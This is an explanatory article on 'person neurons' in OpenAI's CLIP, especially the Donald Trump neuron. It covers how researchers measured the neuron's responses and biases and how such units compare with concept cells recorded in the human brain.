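# Person neurons in CLIP: single units that respond to Donald Trump and other public figures

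## What is a person neuron, and which people have one?

A person neuron is a single unit of an artificial neural network that responds most strongly to one particular person or character, whether the input is a photograph, a drawing or a picture of the written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues reported such units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Distill, March 2021). They found them in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which OpenAI had announced two months earlier. Lady Gaga, Jesus Christ, Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and Spider-Man each had a neuron.

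A neuron in CLIP computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. A photograph of Spider-Man and the word "spider" in black type on a white background share almost no shapes, so a neuron that fires for both must depend on something more abstract than shape. Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal. They compare these neurons to cells that neuroscientists had recorded in the human brain, which respond to one person in much the same way.

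### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has a vision side, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a language side, which turns text into a list of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. They collected the pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included common words from English Wikipedia and the titles of all its articles above a certain search volume, so they would have included the names of many celebrities and politicians.

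The training task is to work out which text belongs to which image. For a batch of N pairs, the computer compares every image with every text, which gives N true pairings and N² − N false ones. Write $I_i$ for the numbers that the vision side produces for image i, and $T_j$ for the numbers that the language side produces for text j. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{I_i \cdot T_j}{\lVert I_i\rVert \, \lVert T_j\rVert}$$

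Training then adjusts both sides to reduce this quantity, the contrastive loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term in the brackets measures how well the matching text stands out from the others for a given image, and the right-hand term does the same for the matching image given a text. The factor α sets how strongly differences in similarity affect both terms, and the model learns it along with its other parameters.

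Suppose a batch holds captioned photographs of a politician at a microphone, a bowl of lemons and a dog on a beach. Three of the nine possible pairings are true. Suppose also that the politician's photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption, 0.2 with the lemon caption and 0.1 with the dog caption. With α = 10, the true caption gets a share of e³/(e³ + e² + e¹), about 0.67, and the left-hand term for this photograph adds about 0.41 to the sum. If training moves the three similarities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the share rises to 0.98 and the term falls to about 0.02. The real batches held 32,768 pairs, so each photograph had 32,767 wrong captions.

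### Where the neurons are

Radford and colleagues trained eight main CLIP models, five of which use a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, to process images. Goh and colleagues worked mostly on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter yields one number for every position on a coarse grid. The numbers from one filter form a channel, and Goh and colleagues usually use "neuron" to mean one channel of the last convolutional layer. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the output of that layer as a block of C × H × W numbers, where C is the number of neurons and H and W are the height and width of the grid. In RN50-x4, C is 2,560. A final pooling step combines the grid positions and reduces the 2,560 channels to the 640 numbers that CLIP compares with a caption.

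Goh and colleagues studied only the vision side of CLIP, so when they write that a neuron responds to a name, they mean that the model received a picture with the name written in it and recognised the writing. CLIP learned to read without being deliberately taught, and Radford and colleagues noticed early in its development that the ability was patchy. When they turned sentences from a standard language test into pictures, a simple classifier working from CLIP's output got 80.5% of them right, about as many as a basic method working from the text itself. On handwritten digits, with no further training, CLIP did worse than one of the simplest classifiers. Goh and colleagues also found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script, such as Arabic or Chinese, with its meaning, so "the written name" here means the name in Latin letters.

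### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to label a neuron. The simplest is the set of images that activate the neuron most, out of a large collection run through the model. Michael Petrov, a member of the team, built the system for doing this at scale, and he and Goh came across the project's first multimodal neuron, the Spider-Man neuron, in its results.

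They also made pictures of English words and recorded which words each neuron responded to most. A unit can respond to such a picture just because it contains text, as Hough, Liu and Ryan (2021) found with a smaller CLIP model in *clip enrichment circuits*. When they fed in a picture of the word "Trump", the most active unit was one that responds to text in general. They then subtracted the activations for a picture of the meaningless string "eeeeee", and the remaining activations pointed to units that respond to the particular word.

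Feature visualization uses no existing pictures of the subject. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation, until the image shows something of what the neuron responds to. Neurons with many kinds of trigger cause trouble here, because the program tends to draw several of them on top of one another or to settle on one and leave out the rest. Goh and colleagues therefore devised a faceted version, which steers the image towards a chosen theme such as faces, text or logos. They collect pictures on the theme and train a simple classifier to tell them from ordinary pictures by the activations in the network's lower layers. The program then looks for the image x that maximises

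$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\left(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\right)$$

In this formula, g(x) is the lower-layer activations, f is the rest of the network up to the neuron, w is the classifier's weights, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The left-hand term is the neuron's activation. The right-hand term rewards signs of the theme, weighted by how much they contribute to that activation, so drawing a face unrelated to the neuron adds little to the objective. The team had difficulty getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

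To see how often this evidence gives a clear answer, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several apparently unrelated things that made sense individually. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. With only 50 neurons, the 95% interval for the interpretable share is wide (64% to 88%), and the team sorted the neurons by its own judgement. The subjects of a polysemantic neuron in CLIP often have an odd verbal link. For example, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Bu and Gandelsman still treat polysemantic neurons as an obstacle in CLIP. However, Cammarata, a member of the 2021 team, argues in the informal research essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in far larger models can now be understood.

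The sample gives no count of person neurons. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the layer's neurons, or roughly a hundred, are for geographical regions, but they give no estimate for people.

### Spider-Man, Jesus and Hitler

The Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in RN50-x4, fires for photographs of people in the costume, comic-book drawings and the written word "spider". It also responds to Peter Parker, the character's secret identity, and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. Goh and colleagues contrast it with a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, which fires for photographs of faces but not significantly for drawings of faces or for text. Number 244 is a person neuron only in a loose sense, since real spiders and spider-shaped icons also activate it. OpenAI likened it to the "Halle Berry" neuron of the brain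 studies, but by OpenAI's own account that cell responded to the actress's name and not to other names.

The Jesus Christ neuron responds to paintings of him, his written name, crosses and crowns of thorns. Its feature visualization shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. The Hitler neuron responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols and historical documents from the period, and its feature visualization shows swastikas and what looks like a Nazi salute. It also responds to loosely related things, such as German food. That association makes more sense if the neuron responds to whatever tends to appear around the same captions than if it simply detects a man's face. Goh and colleagues compare these neurons to topics.

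It is less clear how a picture and a name come to excite the same neuron. Hough, Liu and Ryan traced a few units back through the smaller model and found one that combined a detector for the word "you" with a detector for bloody wounds. They conjectured that a Trump unit might likewise combine a detector for his name with one for his image, but did not show it. By their rough measure, most units in the final layer had already formed earlier in the network, so combining two detectors in that layer would be unusual.

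### Why captions reward knowing public figures

Goh and colleagues explain person neurons by what it takes to caption pictures on the internet. Captioning a stadium photograph requires recognising the sport and may require knowing the players. Photographs of politicians and celebrities giving speeches are among the most popular online, and they are even harder to caption without knowing who the speaker is or what they usually talk about. Some public figures also provoke strong reactions, which may influence the caption regardless of what else is in the picture. Under the contrastive loss, CLIP has to match images to captions in batches of 32,768 pairs. Several photographs in a batch may well show someone at a microphone, and a vision side that detected only "person at microphone" could not match them with the right captions.

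Olah gave a broader explanation in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said the neurons represent context rather than particular words in a caption. Context affects what people write, so they are more likely to mention maple syrup in a caption if the picture comes from Canada. He also said some of the models had a Barack Obama neuron, which responded to Obama's image and name and a little to Michelle Obama and US flags.

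Olah called this his intuition, and the 2021 article does not test it by, say, removing a politician's captions and training again. One piece of indirect support comes from an earlier version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to predict the text itself, without the contrastive loss. The team found that its neurons looked much the same, which suggests that learning from captions matters more than the exact form of the loss.

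### Who gets a neuron

Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. Which people have one varies from model to model and is partly a matter of chance, according to Goh and colleagues. People seem more likely to have one if they are common in the training data and provoke intense reactions. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the team thought data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. In the models they had, some neurons responded weakly to her but more strongly to other things. Entertainers were well represented, and the newsletter Dynamically Typed, in *Three times Distill*, lists Ariana Grande and Lady Gaga among the examples in Goh and colleagues' article. A few neurons responded to people who had committed crimes against humanity.

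The link with prevalence is plausible, but the article doesn't report how often each person appears in the data. Its findings on places are a reason for caution, because every model had a neuron for Australia while some had none for the United Kingdom, and prevalence did not seem to explain the difference. The team guessed that models without a UK neuron represent the UK with a wider Europe neuron, whereas Australia has no similar neighbour to be grouped with. A neuron for a party or country might likewise cover a politician who has no neuron of their own. More recent evidence from language models is consistent with fame playing a role. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found single neurons tied to individual people such as Obama, with the clearest effects for popular subjects.

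Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. Hough, Liu and Ryan also report a "Trump" unit in the smaller model they examined. The CLIP models differ in size but learned from the same collection of images and text, so these findings show that a Trump neuron forms reliably from that data, but not whether one would form in a model trained on other data.

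In November 2024 Olah made a wider claim. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said Trump was "the only person who had always had a dedicated neuron" in the networks his team had looked at, while Obama or Clinton only sometimes had one. He did not say which Clinton, but Fox Business took him to mean Bill in *AI developers discover 'Donald Trump neuron', expert says*. If he meant Hillary, the remark is somewhat at odds with the 2021 article, which reports only weak responses to her.

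Olah also did not list the networks or say what made a neuron "dedicated". The only model he named in that part of the conversation was CLIP, and he was describing his time at OpenAI, so "every neural network" probably meant the CLIP models of the 2021 study. No other models appear in the press coverage. The word "independently" in the Daily Dot's *AI scientists found models are independently developing 'Trump neurons'* (2024) goes further than the evidence, because the models share training data. The 2021 article also sets no threshold for counting a neuron as a particular person's, and Trump's is the only person neuron it measures in detail.

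## What does the Donald Trump neuron respond to, and how was this measured?

The Trump neuron fires strongly for images of Donald Trump in many settings, including effigies and caricatures in various artistic media. It also fires for his political symbols and slogans, such as "Make America Great Again" hats and "The Wall", his promised barrier on the Mexican border. People who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, his vice-president, and Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, activate it more weakly. Its activation is negative for some subjects, and the most negative that Goh and colleagues found included musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and LGBT symbols such as rainbow flags.

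Goh and colleagues made two measurements to find out how consistently the neuron responds and how much weaker its response to Pence is, since a list of examples doesn't show either. For one, they selected images based on how strongly each activated the neuron, then recorded what the images contained. For the other, they chose photographs of particular people and measured how strongly the neuron responded to each photograph.

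### Labelling 650 images

The first method came from earlier work on Inception v1, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues sorted more than 800 images by hand to check that a neuron responded to curves (*Curve Detectors*, 2020). For the Trump neuron, the team recorded its activation on images from the same distribution as CLIP's training data. They divided the range between the lowest and highest activations into equal intervals and sampled a fixed number of images from each. Very high and very low activations are so rare that the team had to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals.

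Cammarata then sorted the sample, about 650 images, into categories. He couldn't see how strongly any image had activated the neuron, so a high number could not tip an ambiguous picture into the Trump category. Finally, the team calculated the share of each label in each interval:

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{interval}) \approx \frac{\text{sampled images in the interval with that label}}{\text{all sampled images in the interval}}$$

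More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Activations are measured from zero in units of the neuron's own standard deviation over the dataset, because their raw scale is arbitrary. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by six standard deviations only about once in a billion draws, but this neuron's activations can reach 30 because their distribution has much thicker tails. Most activations lie near zero, and their frequency falls off roughly exponentially on either side.

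Hiding the activations from the labeller removes one obvious source of bias, but one person did all the labelling, and the team's hypothesis informed his choice of categories. An image could also count as "related to Donald Trump" without showing him, for example if it contained a hat or a slogan. The figure therefore supports the label "Trump and his politics" at least as well as "Trump's face".

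### Precision and recall

The 90% figure measures precision, the share of images above a threshold that fit the label. Recall is the share of all images fitting the label that are above the threshold. Suppose a collection has 1,000 images of Trump, and 100 of them pass the threshold along with 5 images of other things. Precision is 100/105, or 95%, so nearly all the images at the top of the chart show Trump, but recall is only 100/1,000, or 10%.

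Sampling a fixed number of images per interval makes such misses hard to spot. Suppose the other 900 Trump images are scattered among a million images with activations near zero. Someone who labels 30 images from that interval has about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their charts show precision but not recall. In the curve-detector study, the team gave no precision-recall curve, because recall would have depended mostly on the huge number of weak activations, where labelling errors could distort the result badly.

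High precision and low recall do occur together. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured both for units in AlexNet, an older image classifier. One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most. But the collection held 1,241 monarch images, so recall at that threshold was about 5%. The threshold itself limits recall, since even a perfect detector could place only 60 monarchs in its top 60. But 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all, which is stronger evidence that it misses some monarchs.

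Gale and colleagues also tried the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else. More than 99% of the images above it showed something other than a monarch, and they concluded that precision gives a misleadingly high estimate of how selective a unit is. That is a little harsh, because monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the images, and with a subject that rare even a fairly good detector will mostly produce false alarms at a low threshold. Still, the result shows how much a unit's apparent selectivity depends on the threshold. The Trump neuron looks highly selective at 30 standard deviations but would probably look much less so at 5, where there are far more images.

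Precision also doesn't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that fires only for pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every image that activates the neuron shows both a pet and an animal, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. (They call this score recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, whereas Goh and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the label.) Most images related to Trump are also related to American politics, so the label "American politics" might score just as well as "Trump" above 30 standard deviations.

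One measure that Oikarinen and colleagues recommend instead is intersection over union, which is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. "Pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5. In the invented Trump example, the score is only 100/1,005, or about 10%, because intersection over union includes images that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, while precision leaves them out.

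It is also unclear how much the range above 30 standard deviations matters to the model. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured the effect on the model's answers for each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Some neurons responded to different subjects at different activation levels, such as one that responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

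Some CLIP neurons respond to different things at different activation strengths. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations were for flags, country names and other national associations, while its medium ones seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. They describe it as the first neuron they had studied closely with such a distinct change, which suggests they saw no change as abrupt in the Trump neuron.

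### Eleven people at a microphone

The second experiment helps with the problem of breadth, because it compares Trump with other politicians. Goh and colleagues searched Google Images for "X giving a speech at a microphone", with eleven names in place of X. They removed by hand any photograph that didn't clearly show the person's face, measured the activation for each of the rest, and took the median for each person. Their chart has the people in this order:

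1. Nelson Mandela
2. Martin Luther King Jr.
3. Jeff Bezos
4. Steve Jobs
5. Adolf Hitler
6. Barack Obama
7. Ted Cruz
8. Hillary Clinton
9. Steve Bannon
10. Mike Pence
11. Donald Trump

The chart's scale runs from −15 to 45 standard deviations. Each bar marks a median, and a line shows the spread across that person's photographs, but Goh and colleagues do not give the exact values.

This experiment selects photographs by person rather than by activation, so it provides some evidence about recall. A high median for Trump means that typical photographs of him speaking activate the neuron, not only a few extreme ones. The experiment does not measure recall for drawings, hats or written names.

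The order, which appears to run from the lowest median to the highest, also suggests what the neuron tracks. Clinton, who ran against Trump in 2016, ranks above Cruz, a senator from Trump's own party. This makes sense if the neuron responds to whatever tends to appear in the same context as Trump, but not if it responds to political agreement with him. Hitler's place in the middle is evidence against the neuron responding to notorious politicians in general.

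Goh and colleagues were struck by how well the activations matched their informal sense of how closely people are associated. They suggest thinking of a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak". On this view, the response to Pence is part of what the neuron represents, and researchers have to pick a threshold to separate images of Trump from images of people and things around him, because there is no natural boundary.

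### What else the photographs have in common

The search phrase keeps the pose roughly constant, but not the surroundings. Vice-presidents tend to speak at podiums with American flags behind them, while technology executives often speak on a bare stage. Photographs of Pence are a more specific worry, because podiums at the 2016 campaign's events often had Trump's name on them in large letters. A Trump neuron that responds to the written name could fire for such a photograph whoever was speaking. Trump himself may be in the background of some pictures. The only rule Goh and colleagues give for cleaning the data is about whether the person's face is clear.

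One could test this by cropping the photographs to the face, covering any text, or putting the same face in front of different backgrounds. The researchers in the curve-detector study had a similar problem, because many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly were clocks. They traced which features of each image contributed to the activation and drew artificial curves whose angle and radius they could vary one at a time. Goh and colleagues report no equivalent test for the Trump neuron. Their graded result is good evidence of how the neuron responds to photographs of these people as they appear online, but weaker evidence that it links the people themselves.

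Image search also adds bias, because it returns popular pictures rather than a random sample. Goh and colleagues warn that the images collected for a category may not be representative. Search results for King, for example, are probably old black-and-white photographs, which could lower the activation for reasons unrelated to civil rights. But the age of the photographs can't be the whole explanation. Photographs of Hitler are probably also old and black-and-white, yet he ranks above King on the chart, and above Bezos and Jobs, whose photographs are far more recent.

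### Images of black and gay rights

While labelling images for the first experiment, the team noticed that pictures related to black and gay rights consistently caused strong negative activations. The category is rare in the dataset, so there were only four such pictures. To get more, the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each, without looking at the activations first.

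Most of the 20 images produced activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific, easily recognised symbols lowered the activation more. Rainbow flags and photographs of King were consistently at −4 or lower, while a picture of several black teenagers with raised fists reached only −2.5. This difference is some evidence against the simpler explanation that the neuron just has low activations for protests.

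The follow-up makes it unlikely that the original four images were a fluke. But 20 top search results are a small sample, and Goh and colleagues report no comparison with searches such as "workers' rights" or "animal rights". The negative values are also smaller in size than the positive ones. The neuron goes above 30 for images of Trump, but only down to about −6 for these images.

Goh and colleagues observe that the images with the most negative activations for a neuron can often be seen, in a very abstract way, as its opposite. The mental illness neuron has its most negative activations for sports, exercise and music events. The curve neuron suggests a slightly different reading, because straight lines and images without curves gave it activations near zero, while curves facing the wrong way gave it the most negative ones. So a strongly negative activation may mark something related to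 the neuron's subject that has to be distinguished from it, such as another famous figure who gives speeches. This would explain the result for King quite well, but the result for Fortnite less easily.

### What happens to a negative activation

Whatever the reason for the negative values, the next layer of CLIP never receives them. The last block of the vision side ends in a ReLU, a step that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Backprop, a software library that includes a copy of CLIP's code, has the ReLU immediately before the final pooling step. Hough, Liu and Ryan describe the same arrangement in the smaller model they studied. For one neuron at one position on the grid, the calculation is

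$$z = c + r, \qquad a = \max(0, z)$$

where c comes from the convolutions in the last block, r is the output of the previous block, and a is the number that goes on to the pooling step. Since a can't be negative, the negative values in both Trump experiments must be values of z, from before the ReLU. And since r has already been through a ReLU of its own, it can't be negative either. A negative z therefore always comes from the last block, whose contribution c outweighs whatever the previous block passed along.

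Suppose a rainbow flag gives z = −6 and a bowl of lemons gives z = −0.5. The ReLU turns both into zero, so this neuron's output does not distinguish the two images, though the other 2,559 neurons in the layer may well do so. During training, a small change in a negative z does not change the output, so the contrastive loss does not favor −6 over −3. The exact ordering among the "opposites" is probably a by-product of weights that training adjusted in response to other images.

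Negative contributions can still matter when a picture contains several things. If a Trump rally alone would give z = 20 and a rainbow flag in the crowd lowers it by 5, the pooling step receives 15 instead of 20. The ReLU also acts on each grid position separately, so a picture whose average is negative may still produce positive outputs at a few positions.

The Trump neuron outputs zero when CLIP processes a picture of King, so it would be wrong to conclude from the finding about black and gay rights that CLIP sends an "anti-Trump" signal. Cammarata and colleagues study values from before the ReLU because these values show how close a neuron is to firing, and that is the safer way to read them here. An image at −6 is further from activating the Trump neuron than an image at −0.5.

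### Bias in the associations

Goh and colleagues preface their discussion of person neurons by saying that they are describing what the model learned from the internet, not endorsing it. They regard neurons for sensitive subjects as a warning sign of bias, since the associated images may reflect prejudice and later parts of the model may use the neurons in a biased way. But they don't treat such a neuron as proof of bias. For example, a neuron for hateful content might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

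In its own summary, OpenAI listed a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It expected such associations to remain in systems built on CLIP, even if developers trained the model further, and said many of the resulting biased behaviours would be hard to anticipate.

The Trump neuron's positive associations can lead to biased behaviour more directly than its negative ones. A red campaign hat or a slogan on a sign can raise the activation that reaches the pooling step, and might make a picture match a caption about Trump more closely even when he isn't in it. But neither Trump experiment measured how well captions matched. Testing whether CLIP treats pictures of black or gay activists unfairly would require comparing the captions it matches to those pictures with the captions it matches to similar pictures of other people.

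## How alike are person neurons and the brain's concept cells?

Goh and colleagues credit Cammarata, who labelled the images for the Trump neuron, with noticing that CLIP's multimodal neurons resemble concept cells in the human brain. Each concept cell responds to a particular person or thing, whether the patient sees a photograph of it, reads its name or hears the name spoken. Researchers record these cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is central to memory.

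### Recording single cells in patients

The recordings come from people with epilepsy whose seizures do not respond to drugs. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin, but to find it they may have to leave electrodes in the brain for days or weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Wires 40 micrometres wide protrude from the tip of each electrode and pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby cells. A program sorts the spikes by shape to work out which came from the same cell. It can't always tell nearby cells apart, so researchers speak of "units", some of which are single cells and some small groups.

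Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Doctors had placed the electrodes for medical reasons alone, so the researchers could not choose which cells to study. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. In a later session they showed three to eight views of each subject that had produced a response. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same subject, usually a person.

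### Photographs, names and voices

The best-known of these cells was in the hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired for all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and for none of the other 80, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. The cell was otherwise almost silent, but a picture of Aniston alone produced nearly five spikes on average, about 30 standard deviations above its baseline. This figure isn't comparable to the Trump study's threshold of 30 standard deviations, because the standard deviation here measures only the cell's noise before a picture appears.

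A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to her written name. These share no visual feature, so the cell must depend on who the pictures and letters refer to. The same reasoning applies to CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, and this is the strongest similarity between person neurons and concept cells.

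In 2009 Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues tested names spoken by a computer as well as pictures and written names. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes their description of a hippocampal cell that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, her written name and her spoken name. It fired more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Such cells can also respond to smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) reports an amygdala cell that responded to a picture of a banana, its odour and the written word "banana".

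CLIP's vision side cannot process sounds or smells. Goh and colleagues suggest that the language side might play a role a little like hearing. But training explicitly pushes the two sides to agree, so the researchers find a match between them less interesting than a vision-side neuron that responds to both faces and written names.

Only some selective brain cells respond to names. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 339 that responded to at least one picture. After they set aside 25 that responded to more than one picture, 86 of the remaining 314 (27%) also responded to the written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, an area beside the hippocampus. The Halle Berry cell is therefore an example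 of the region's most abstract cells and isn't typical of its selective cells.

Some neuroscientists also doubt that the responses are about identity. Cao, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some cells in the hippocampus and amygdala respond to visual features that similar-looking faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that the study showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold, so many of the responses could be false positives. Quian Quiroga, a discoverer of concept cells, has a stake in this. Still, shared facial features can't explain why a cell responds to a written or spoken name.

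### Associated people

Goh and colleagues match several of their neurons with brain cells. They compare the Trump neuron to a cell for Bill Clinton, and a Star Wars neuron to a cell that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. They found no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but their neuron for *Friends*, the television series she starred in, fires for her. These pairs show that the two systems can have similar subjects, but they are weaker evidence about whether the units behave alike. Quian Quiroga and colleagues mention the Clinton cell only in passing, as one that responded to three very different pictures of him, so there is no chart of its graded responses to compare with the Trump neuron's.

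Person neurons and concept cells both respond to people associated with their main subject, but more weakly. The Winfrey cell responds to Goldberg much as the Trump neuron responds to Pence. It is less clear whether the associations have the same source.

The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, another star of *Friends*. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, conclude that the cell probably represented the series, which would make it very similar to CLIP's *Friends* neuron. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that it didn't respond to other members of the cast. They describe a similar cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They think such links come from the patient's own experiences and not from general knowledge.

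If concept cells link things through personal experience, they are less like CLIP's neurons than they look. CLIP learned from captions that many people wrote, so its associations should be ones that many people share, and a *Friends* neuron should respond to most of the cast. But the evidence for personal links is suggestive at best. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*, and admit that they can't tell whether it reflects a memory of watching the film or just knowledge of who was in it. General knowledge also seems to shape activity in the region as a whole. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 4,917 units. A program could identify a picture's category from their combined activity, even for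 pictures it had not been trained on.

Concept cells can also learn new associations quickly. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment in which researchers identified a cell's preferred person, then showed composite pictures of that person at a landmark, such as Aniston at the Eiffel Tower. After several showings, cells that had not responded to the landmark began to do so. CLIP's weights stay fixed after training, so showing it the same composite would not change how its neurons respond.

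Familiarity seems to matter in both systems. In their 2014 review, Rey and colleagues say that pictures of relatives and of the researchers are the most likely to produce responses in a patient, followed by pictures of celebrities and then strangers. Patients first meet the researchers in hospital, so the cells must start responding to them within days. This pattern resembles the suggestion that CLIP develops neurons for people who are common in its data and provoke strong reactions. But each patient knows different people, whereas all the CLIP models learned from the same data.

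### Recognition and memory

Concept cells usually start firing about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. The visual areas that feed into the medial temporal lobe respond after about 100 milliseconds, and a direct connection would not account for such a long gap. The brain probably does something else in between, perhaps combining information from several areas. CLIP's vision side has no similar delay, because it passes each picture through its layers once, in a fixed order.

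The cells' firing also depends on whether the patient recognises the person. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* (Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga, 2014) describes experiments that flashed a picture so briefly that patients recognised it only some of the time. The cells fired only when the patient recognised the person, even though the picture and its duration were identical. Kubska and Kamiński cite other recordings in which the link with awareness was gradual, with some response to pictures that the patient had not consciously seen. CLIP's neurons can't vary in this way, because the same picture always gives the same activation.

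People with damage to the medial temporal lobe can still recognise faces they knew before, but their memory of events is severely impaired. Navajas and colleagues therefore think that recognition happens elsewhere, and that concept cells then connect the person to memories and context. But CLIP's person neurons lie on the only route from the picture to the model's output, so they are part of how CLIP recognises someone.

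The sleep study provides direct evidence that concept cells are linked to memory. Niediek and colleagues made up a story for each patient from pictures that the patient's cells had responded to, and asked the patient to learn and retell it. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their subject's picture appeared, while the patient was trying to recall it with nothing related in view. The cells became active again during deep sleep that night, though not in the order of the story. A CLIP neuron, by contrast, produces a number only when the model receives an image, and the model keeps no record of the images it has processed.

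*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a cell's response to a person changes with the story around them. Patients learned two stories about each of two people. In one story, for example, the narrator met Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Of 33 units that responded to a person or place, 32 responded equally in both stories. From the activity of all the recorded units, a program could identify the person 84% of the time but the story only 46%, when guessing would give 50%.

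The experiments on concept cells and the Trump neuron varied different things, so they are only weak evidence that concept cells depend less on context, even though the Trump neuron also fires for hats and slogans. The stories showed the time, the place and the person on separate screens, whereas a hat or a podium is in the same picture as the face. The Aniston cell didn't fire when Brad Pitt stood beside her, which suggests that the rest of the picture can affect a concept cell's response too.

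### Grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one person, such as your grandmother, and to nothing else. Roy traces the term to Jerry Lettvin in 1969. *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts how science writers quickly connected it with the Aniston cell. The cell's discoverers were more cautious, noting in 2005 that some units responded to more than one person and that a short session could test only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. Four of the five discoverers later rejected the grandmother-cell idea in *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues, 2008).

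There is also a statistical argument against it. If each cell responded to only one thing, researchers who showed patients about a hundred pictures would hardly ever find a match. Suppose a patient can recognise U people and things, and each cell responds to k of them. If researchers show S of these at random, the chance that a given cell responds to at least one is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{U}\right)^{S}$$

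If U is 20,000, which is only a guess, and S is 94, the average in the 2005 screening sessions, then with k = 1, P is about 0.5%. Fewer than five of the 993 units should then have responded, but 132 did, which fits a k of about 30.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues made a more careful estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006). According to a 2014 review by Rey and colleagues, the estimate was that each cell responds to 50 to 150 people or objects, and that fewer than a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons help represent any one of them. Discover magazine (2009) reported a lower figure from Quian Quiroga of a few dozen images per neuron.

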